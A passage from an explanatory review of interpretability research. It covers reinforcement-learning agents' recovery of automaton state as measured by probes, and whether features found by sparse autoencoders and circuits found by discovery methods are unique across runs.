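Allchin computes the best possible success rate by working backwards from the end. Let *V*(*q*, *r*) be the chance of success from state *q* with *r* steps left, let *c* be the probability that the agent controls a step, and let δ(*q*, *a*) be the state that follows *q* on symbol *a*. Then *V*(*q*, 0) is 1 for an accepting state and 0 for any other, and

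*V*(*q*, *r*) = *c* · max *V*(δ(*q*, *a*), *r* − 1) + (1 − *c*) · mean *V*(δ(*q*, *a*), *r* − 1),

where the maximum and the mean are over the symbols *a*.

With one step left in the parity task, an agent that controls the step always succeeds, and a random symbol succeeds half the time. Each case has probability ½, so the value from either state is ½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = 0.75. Since the two states have equal values, adding earlier steps doesn't change the value, and the best success rate is 75% for strings of any length. Random play succeeds 50% of the time. Dividing by the best rate gives a normalised reward of 0.67 for random play and 1 for the best play.

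### Separating missing knowledge from poor control

The main agent is a GRU, a type of recurrent network, with about 63,000 weights. To check whether this architecture can track the state, Allchin trained it with a label for the state at every step. It predicted the state with accuracy 1.00, even on strings four times as long as those in training. So if the agent fails to learn the state from reward, the architecture is not the cause. A transformer's accuracy was at chance on the longer parity strings.

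After the agent trains on reward, a linear probe predicts the state from the agent's activations. The probe's gain is its accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. Recovery is this gain divided by the largest possible gain, so 0 means the probe is no better than guessing and 1 means it is perfect.

Comparing the agent's reward with the probe's gain distinguishes two kinds of failure. On a task that rewards strings ending in 1000, the agent earned 41% of the best possible reward, although the probe's gain was 0.62. The agent had the information but controlled the automaton badly. On a task based on the checksum in product barcodes, the agent earned 18% and the probe's gain was only 0.03.

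An intervention tests whether the agent uses the state that the probe finds. Allchin moves the activations along the direction for another state and checks whether the agent's preferred action changes to the one that state requires. In seven agents that had received extra training to predict the state, this happened in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits of the same size. In five agents trained on reward alone to produce strings ending in 101, it happened in 4% to 47% of cases, and two of these agents were no more sensitive to these edits than to random ones.

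### The training algorithm matters

Allchin compared two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO. A2C makes actions more likely when the reward is higher than expected. PPO does this too, but it reuses each batch of episodes for several limited updates and, in these experiments, estimates each action's contribution better. Each algorithm either credited every action with the full final reward or gave less credit to earlier actions. The second task rewards strings that are multiples of three when read as binary numbers. Each entry is an average over five runs.

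| Algorithm and credit | Parity reward | Parity probe gain | Multiples of 3 reward | Multiples of 3 probe gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, full | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, full | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Random play | 0.67 | | 0.48 | |

With state labels, the same network reached gains of about 0.46 on parity and 0.60 on multiples of three. Changing the algorithm generally had a larger effect than changing the credit rule. This matched one of two hypotheses that Allchin wrote down before the PPO runs.

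Training A2C with full credit for five times as long raised the reward on multiples of three to 0.95 and the probe gain to 0.34, so the earlier failure there was due to too little training. On parity, the reward stayed at the level of random play and the probe gain stayed at 0.02.

Changing the divisor *k* in the multiples task changes the number of states. The automaton stores the remainder after division by *k*. When it reads a new digit, it doubles the remainder and adds the digit, modulo *k*. For *k* = 2, this is the last-bit machine. The last column compares the probe gain with that of an agent trained on both reward and state labels.

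| *k* | PPO reward | Probe gain | Share of the gain with state labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

A network trained on reward learns less of the state as the counter grows, although the decline is not steady and results vary widely between runs with the same *k*. Adding state labels raised the normalised reward by 0.43 at *k* = 11 but made almost no difference at *k* = 2 and 3.

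### Automata that never forget

Parity and last bit both have two states, so the number of states does not explain the difficulty by itself. Parity is a permutation automaton, which means that no symbol sends two different states to the same state. Two strings that have led to different states will therefore stay in different states if the same symbols follow, so a single early 1 affects the parity state forever. The last-bit machine is not a permutation automaton, because each new symbol sets the state regardless of what came before, and an agent only has to remember the latest symbol.

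Allchin used 153 new random automata, with three to seven states and two or three symbols, to test whether this property predicts failure. The GRU could learn the state from labels for every automaton. Allchin then trained the PPO agents on reward, with five runs on each automaton. The state counts as recovered if average recovery is at least 0.5, and the reward counts as high if it is at least 85% of the best possible.

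| Automata | Total | State not recovered | State recovered, low reward | State recovered, high reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

The agents failed to recover the state for 83% of the permutation automata and 40% of the others. The result does not depend much on the probe. A non-linear probe gave the same result for 103 of the 106 failures. The failure rate for permutation automata stayed between 75% and 87% for recovery thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7.

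The property is less useful for predicting failures in general. Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata, which are rare among random ones. If they made up 1% of a population and the failure rates stayed the same, about 98% of all failures would involve other automata. None of the seven automata extracted from records of real business and hospital processes were permutation automata, and agents could learn all seven.

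An earlier version of the prediction also used a measure of how much control the agent has. It ranked 15 hand-picked tasks perfectly but failed on the new automata. It rated 38 permutation automata as easy, but agents did not recover the state for 30 of them.

Agents rarely earned a high reward without recovering the state. Only two of the 106 automata in the "not recovered" column had a reward of at least 85%, and the median was 48%. Agents had recovered the state in 26 of the 28 automata with high rewards. High reward was therefore fairly good evidence in this experiment that an agent had recovered the state, but not proof. Low reward was less informative, because it occurred both when agents had recovered the state and when they had not.

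### Why reward may not reach early actions

Allchin proposes that random symbols hide the effect of early actions on the reward. Suppose the agent chooses a symbol in the parity task, a random symbol follows, and the agent does not react to either. The final count is then even with probability ½ whatever the agent chose, so the reward contains no information about that choice. But an early action can determine the outcome in a task where an accepting state, once reached, is permanent.

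A theorem makes this precise. With *s* steps still to come, an action's expected contribution to the update of the agent's weights is at most

*B* √*n* (*c* + (1 − *c*)σ)^*s*.

Here *n* is the number of states, *B* is an upper limit on how sensitive the agent's choices are to its weights, and σ measures how much of the difference between states can remain after one random symbol. For parity, σ is 0, so with *c* = ½ the last factor halves at every step and is below 0.001 after ten steps. For multiples of five, σ is about 0.81, and the factor is still 0.37 after ten steps.

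The theorem assumes a permutation automaton with σ below 1, and later actions that do not depend on this action or on any symbol after it. An untrained agent that ignores the string satisfies the second assumption, but an agent that has begun to track the state does not. The bound therefore applies to the start of training and does not prove that learning is impossible. It also does not cover the last action, which always decides the outcome in the parity task. The agent has difficulty with that action because the right choice depends on the parity of the earlier symbols, which it has not yet learned to represent.

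The bound does not explain the effect of counter size either. For multiples of *k*, with *k* odd, σ is cos(π/*k*), which rises from 0.5 at *k* = 3 to 0.96 at *k* = 11. The bound therefore allows early actions more credit on larger counters, but agents recovered less of the state there. The mechanism also does not explain most of the failures on other automata, where early symbols continue to affect the reward.

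### Adding information about the state

State labels avoid the problem because they give the network the correct state at every step. Prediction is useful only if the state affects what the network has to predict. On the street map, the legal turns depend on the location. In Allchin's parity task, the environment's symbols are random regardless of the state, so the network learns nothing about parity by predicting them. Adding a loss for predicting the current symbol did not improve results on parity or multiples of three.

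Allchin therefore added a second stream of symbols to the multiples-of-five task. At each step, the extra symbol identified the current state with probability 10% and was otherwise random. Nothing marked which symbols were genuine. In one condition, the agent also had to predict the extra symbol before seeing it. In another experiment, the agent instead had a "hold" action that left the state unchanged.

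| Condition | Reward | Probe gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Hold action | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Extra symbols | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Extra symbols and prediction loss | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The last condition matches the gain of an agent that receives state labels. Most of the improvement comes from the extra symbols, but the prediction loss matters more on long strings, where it raised the reward from 0.61 to 0.80. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the first two rows average only three runs, and five runs of the reward-only condition in the counter experiment averaged 0.72. Allchin tested these remedies only on multiples of five.

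The hand-made automata in the study have at most 11 states. The largest automaton, for the barcode checksum, has 20, and RPNI extracted it from labelled examples of a real checksum rule, so the difficult structure does occur in practice. The failures depend on the algorithm and the budget, and longer training might remove some of them.

### Language models

Allchin's tests on language models are preliminary. The Qwen2.5 models had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, received each step as text and had to act without writing out any reasoning. Even with state labels, fine-tuning on multiples of three, five and seven recovered only 0.48 to 0.62 of the possible gain on strings of eight symbols, and 0.13 to 0.25 on strings of 24. Larger models did no better on the longer strings. Each figure comes from a single run, so it doesn't establish the most the model could learn.

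Trained with reward alone, the 3-billion-parameter model came close to the best possible reward on multiples of seven in five of six runs, but it did not stay there in any of them. In four runs, the reward fell below that of random play. In one of these four, a probe still identified the state with an accuracy of 0.78, where chance is at most 0.20. There was no case of high reward without the state, but this was a weak test because a probe could already read the state with an accuracy of 0.87 before training.

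*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests newer models with four kinds of update to stored values. At the first and easiest level, a value never changes after it is assigned. At the second, a new value overwrites the old one, as in the last-bit task. At the third, a value changes by a fixed amount and wraps around at a limit, as parity does when it adds 1 modulo 2. At the fourth, variables swap values.

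Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash all did well on the first two levels. On the last two, their accuracy fell to chance when the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The researchers also trained small networks on versions of these tasks with up to 256 updates. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent architecture, stayed accurate for 64,000 updates on the first three levels, but transformers did not.

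The benchmark scores only the answers, so it cannot show whether a frontier model lost the state or failed to use it. Smaller open models did much better when the updates appeared in the style of a familiar benchmark than when the same updates appeared as changes to spreadsheet cells.

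## Whether features and circuits found without labels are unique

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of features from a network's activations alone, without the human-written list of concepts that probes and naming methods start from. Circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour, also works without labels for internal concepts. With either method, a second run may find different features or circuits that fit the network equally well.

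### How an SAE learns its dictionary

An SAE turns an activation vector *h* into a long list of numbers *z*, called a code, and then tries to rebuild *h* from the code:

*z* = σ(*Wh* + *b*) and *ĥ* = *Dz* + *b*′

The columns of *D* are the features, and each number in the code is the amount of one feature to add. Training reduces the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*. The function σ makes the code sparse. In a TopK SAE, it keeps the *k* largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Older SAEs use max(*x*, 0) as σ and add a penalty on the size of the code to the loss.

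The order of the features is arbitrary, so a dictionary can be unique only up to reordering. Even ignoring order, several dictionaries may fit. Suppose all activations lie in a plane and the SAE may use two features at a time. One dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another contains (2, 1) and (1, 2). The activation (4, 5) equals 4 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0, 1) and also 1 × (2, 1) + 2 × (1, 2). Most SAEs allow only non-negative codes, so the second dictionary works only for activations that lie between its two features. If all activations lie there, we cannot distinguish the dictionaries by reconstruction error.

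The choice still matters when editing features, because deleting the feature (1, 0) from the activation leaves (0, 5), while deleting (2, 1) leaves (2, 4).

If only one feature is active at a time, the ambiguity disappears. The activations then lie along a few lines through the origin, and a dictionary with one feature per line has to match those lines.

### What changes with the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, raised the concern that real SAEs have this problem. They trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared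 30%. Some unshared features had clear explanations, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, differing only in their seed, on 768-dimensional activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. For each feature in one SAE, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Unrelated directions in 768 dimensions almost never reach this threshold, but matching features can still be up to about 45 degrees apart.

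On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About half of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The paper's tables differ slightly for this setting, with 52% stable and 10% unstable in one and 45% and 8% in the other. Paulo and Belrose found a much lower average, 42%, for Pythia, but they also required the encoder weights to match, and they studied other models and layers.

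With more training data, the share of unstable features fell at first but levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. The type of sparse autoencoder made a larger difference than the amount of data.

| Type of SAE | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
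| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The more reproducible types of SAE reconstruct the activations less accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this trade-off by pooling features from several runs, keeping the ones that reappeared most often and briefly training the resulting SAE. It had far fewer unstable features and about the same explained variance. This method requires training several SAEs first, so it does not make a single run more reliable.

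### What the unstable features are

Unstable features mostly respond to spelling. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11.3% for stable features. One unstable feature responds to words that start with "Tro", while a stable one responds to "so as to" and similar phrases.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the two groups matter by deleting either a set of stable features from the codes or four times as many unstable ones. The factor of four more than makes up for the rarity of unstable features, which are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Deleting unstable features hardly affected the reconstruction, and GPT-2 predicted the next token almost as well from the altered activations, whereas deleting stable features did much more damage. These results are averages over ordinary text, so a feature that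 is active on one token in a thousand could still be important for a rare behaviour.

Individual unstable features rarely reappear in other SAEs, but the region they occupy does. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features account for another SAE's unstable features almost as well as for its own. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one SAE worked about equally well on others. This suggests that the SAEs choose different features within a shared region, as in the example of the plane. But the region is large, with an effective rank of about 60% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for stable features, so some overlap between runs is expected.

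Gerasimov and colleagues also tested the explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of these features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. A free choice of directions within the plane can't fully explain this low rate, because if each SAE had spread 20 features around the plane, nearly every direction would have had a match within 45 degrees. Either the learned features also contain directions from outside the plane, or the SAEs placed only a few features in it.

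### Which assumptions make concepts unique

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a general way to check whether a method's assumptions are strong enough to identify the concepts. They treat the concepts as hidden variables that an unknown mixing process turns into activations. Under their conditions, if two such models produce the same distribution of activations, a one-to-one map converts the concepts of one model into those of the other. This map must be compatible with the assumptions about how the concepts are distributed and how they are mixed. The concepts are identifiable if the only maps that satisfy both sets of assumptions are harmless ones, such as reordering the concepts.

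Independent component analysis assumes that the data are a linear mixture of the concepts. Under that assumption alone, any invertible linear transformation of the concepts fits the data equally well. If we also assume that the concepts are independent and non-Gaussian with equal variance, only their order and signs remain undetermined.

For sparse dictionaries, the concepts are unique up to order and scale if at most *k* are active at once and any 2*k* features are linearly independent. The independence condition also appears in Zhou and Klindt's work. Features in a plane don't meet it for *k* = 2, because no four vectors in a plane are linearly independent. The result also assumes that every combination of *k* concepts occurs with positive probability. An SAE with 16,384 features, 64 active at once, has more than 10^180 such combinations, and no text contains them all.

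Ordinary SAEs do not enforce independence, so the guarantee does not cover them. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking a dictionary after training, but *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out that computing the smallest set of dependent features is NP-hard. A common shortcut uses the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two features. If this number times 2*k* − 1 is less than one, the sparse codes are unique. For *k* = 64, every absolute similarity would have to be below 0.008. But among any 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, at least one pair has an absolute similarity of 0.035 or more, so no dictionary of this size can pass this test at *k* = 64.

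Exact independence is easy to achieve, since a dictionary chosen at random almost surely has it when 2*k* is no larger than the number of dimensions. The greater difficulty is that SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately. When an SAE leaves a tenth of the variance unexplained, many codes with slightly different reconstructions can fit the activations within that error.

### The same dictionary with different codes

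Even if every run found the same dictionary, the codes could differ. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves this with a dictionary that contains two bases for the same plane. In the example above, the dictionary would contain all four vectors. One encoder could then describe (4, 5) with (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (2, 1) and (1, 2), so the two codes would share no active features.

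The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that training produces them. In the proof, all the features lie in a *k*-dimensional subspace, so the dictionary cannot reconstruct activations outside it. The codes may also be negative, which most SAEs do not allow.

To exclude such cases, Nelson and colleagues require that the dictionary roughly preserve the length of a code:

(1 − δ)‖*z*‖² ≤ ‖*Dz*‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖*z*‖²

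The standard version of this condition, the restricted isometry property, is impractical to check because it covers every sparse code. The approximate version covers only codes built from features that are active on some pair of actual inputs. The vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. After both are rescaled to length 1, the code that adds one and subtracts the other has a squared length of 2, but its reconstruction has a squared length of 0.4. This is an 80% drop, so δ must be at least 0.8. With all four vectors in the dictionary, some non-zero codes reconstruct to zero, so δ cannot be below 1.

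If two SAEs satisfy the condition with δ below 1 and have small enough reconstruction error, their dictionaries and codes are nearly the same up to order and sign. The theorem also requires varied data. For example, each feature must have two inputs that share only that feature. While checking the proof with the proof assistant Lean, Nelson and colleagues found that one of their original assumptions about variety was too weak and replaced it.

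The theorem requires a far smaller error than SAEs achieve. With 40 active features and activations of length 1, its assumptions require an error below about 0.007 on every input, even for the best possible δ. The typical error in the experiments on Pythia-160M was about 0.4.

Those experiments added three changes to a TopK SAE, one at a time: allowing negative codes, penalising violations of the length condition, and using an encoder that refines its answer in several steps. The last column is an estimate based on the average overlap between the active features of two runs.

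| SAE for Pythia-160M | Squared error | Dictionary similarity | Active features shared, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | about 23 |
| Negative codes allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | about 31 |
| Length penalty added | 0.179 | 0.86 | about 28 |
| Multistep encoder added | 0.148 | 0.80 | about 22 |

The whole improvement in shared features came from allowing negative codes. The length penalty made the dictionary satisfy the condition better, but the runs shared fewer active features, though on an image model the penalty increased the overlap. The multistep encoder had the lowest error and the lowest overlap, although on artificial data it made the runs agree almost perfectly. Nelson and colleagues suspect that runs trained on real activations get stuck in different solutions, which their theorem does not rule out at these error levels.

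### Several circuits in one network

A circuit is a set of components and connections that reproduces a behaviour when researchers disable the rest of the network. A network with four hidden units is enough to show that several circuits can do this. Its inputs are two binary digits, *a* and *b*, and it must answer yes if they differ. The units compute

*h*₁ = max(*a* − *b*, 0), *h*₂ = max(*b* − *a*, 0), *h*₃ = *a* + *b*, *h*₄ = max(*a* + *b* − 1, 0),

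and the network answers yes if *h*₁/2 + *h*₂/2 + *h*₃/2 − *h*₄ is above ¼.

| *a*, *b* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | *h*₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If we set *h*₃ and *h*₄ to zero, the network still gives the right answer for every input, because the other two units detect the two ways the digits can differ. It also does so if we set *h*₁ and *h*₂ to zero instead, because the remaining units count the 1s and correct the result when there are two. Of the 15 possible sets of units, six give the right answer for every input.

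Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched small trained networks exhaustively. In a network for the same task, they found 85 circuits that reproduce its behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit can have several valid interpretations. They also started from candidate algorithms and searched for parts of the network that match the algorithms' variables. The usual test for a match copies that part's activations from a run on another input, then checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 mappings between variables and network parts that passed perfectly. Different algorithms can pass on the same network, and one algorithm can match several parts of it.

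Researchers cannot search a language model exhaustively, but they can run a discovery method repeatedly. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When a sequence from earlier in the prompt appeared again, the models had to copy the word that had followed it. The researchers varied how common the words were and repeated each extraction three times with new samples of words.

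The circuits for different groups of words had different connections, even when the words were equally common. But connections that appeared only in circuits for rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of the word groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests correctly detected different mechanisms.

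### Whether an explanation only has to be useful

Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that explanations need not be unique as long as they are useful. This holds for some purposes, such as predicting the four-unit network's answers, for which either pair of units is enough. The Pythia circuits are interchangeable in the same way. But an engineer who tried to disable the behaviour by deleting *h*₁ and *h*₂ would fail, because the other pair would still give the right answers.

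An explanation's usefulness can also depend on whether two people would reach the same conclusion. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether two analysts who chose different reasonable settings for finding a circuit would file compatible statements about the same model. The model, GPT-2 small, had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Mahale combined the options for seven choices, such as how to disable a connection and how to score a circuit, into 15,840 settings. A fixed program then turned the circuit from each setting into a short statement about its size and the layers it mainly used.

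Only 7,561 settings produced a circuit, and 73.2% of pairs of these settings gave different statements. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) attributed it to late layers. Using the same score throughout reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%.

These figures probably exaggerate how much careful analysts would disagree. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, and a third of them had only 10. One of the four scores accepted almost every circuit and supplied half of the sample. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and looked only at the layers, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. This shows that the method finds some real structure, though the disagreement is still too high for an audit.

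The circuits in this study also behaved differently from one another, agreeing little more than they would by chance. Makou and colleagues found the opposite, but they used one method throughout and chose its settings so that the circuits performed well. Circuits may therefore be interchangeable only if they closely reproduce the full model's behaviour.

### Whether stricter tests leave one circuit

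Another reply, that the usual tests are too weak and stricter ones would leave a single explanation, fails for at least one stricter test. Suppose we also require that removing a circuit breaks the behaviour. In the four-unit network, this excludes both pairs, since each can do the task without the other. But three sets of three units still pass, as does the whole network. For example, {*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₄} passes because it answers correctly alone, and removing it leaves only *h*₃, which wrongly answers yes when both digits are 1.

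If a circuit must reproduce the network's exact output, not just its answer, only the whole network qualifies. The explanation is then unique, but it no longer simplifies anything. In a large model, the same requirement would probably rule out every circuit small enough to understand.

Stricter evaluation can also reveal that different sets of connections could do the same job. When testing a circuit, many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component, including those the discovery method did not select. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. The extra connections made the circuits look more complete than they were and hid the alternatives.

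### Features and circuits that are reproducible but wrong

Agreement between runs is evidence that a method has found something in the network. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable across runs, although automatic explanations of them could still score highly. Stability was therefore a better indicator than explanation scores that the network lacked learned structure.

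But every run can also learn the same wrong features. Suppose a network represents "starts with L" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the word is "lion". The activation is then (1, 0) for other words that start with L and (1, 1) for "lion". An SAE with two features, only one of which can be active at a time, can reconstruct both activations perfectly only if its features point along (1, 0) and (1, 1). Every successful run therefore learns the same dictionary, but its "starts with L" feature is inactive on "lion", and its other feature merges two of the network's concepts. Paulo and Belrose mention a similar case from earlier work on real SAEs.

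Circuit discovery can make the same mistake on every run. Suppose a program tries deleting the units of the four-unit network in the order *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃, *h*₄, and restores any unit whose deletion changes an answer. It will always keep *h*₃ and *h*₄ and miss the other half of the mechanism, *h*₁ and *h*₂, which can also do the whole task alone.
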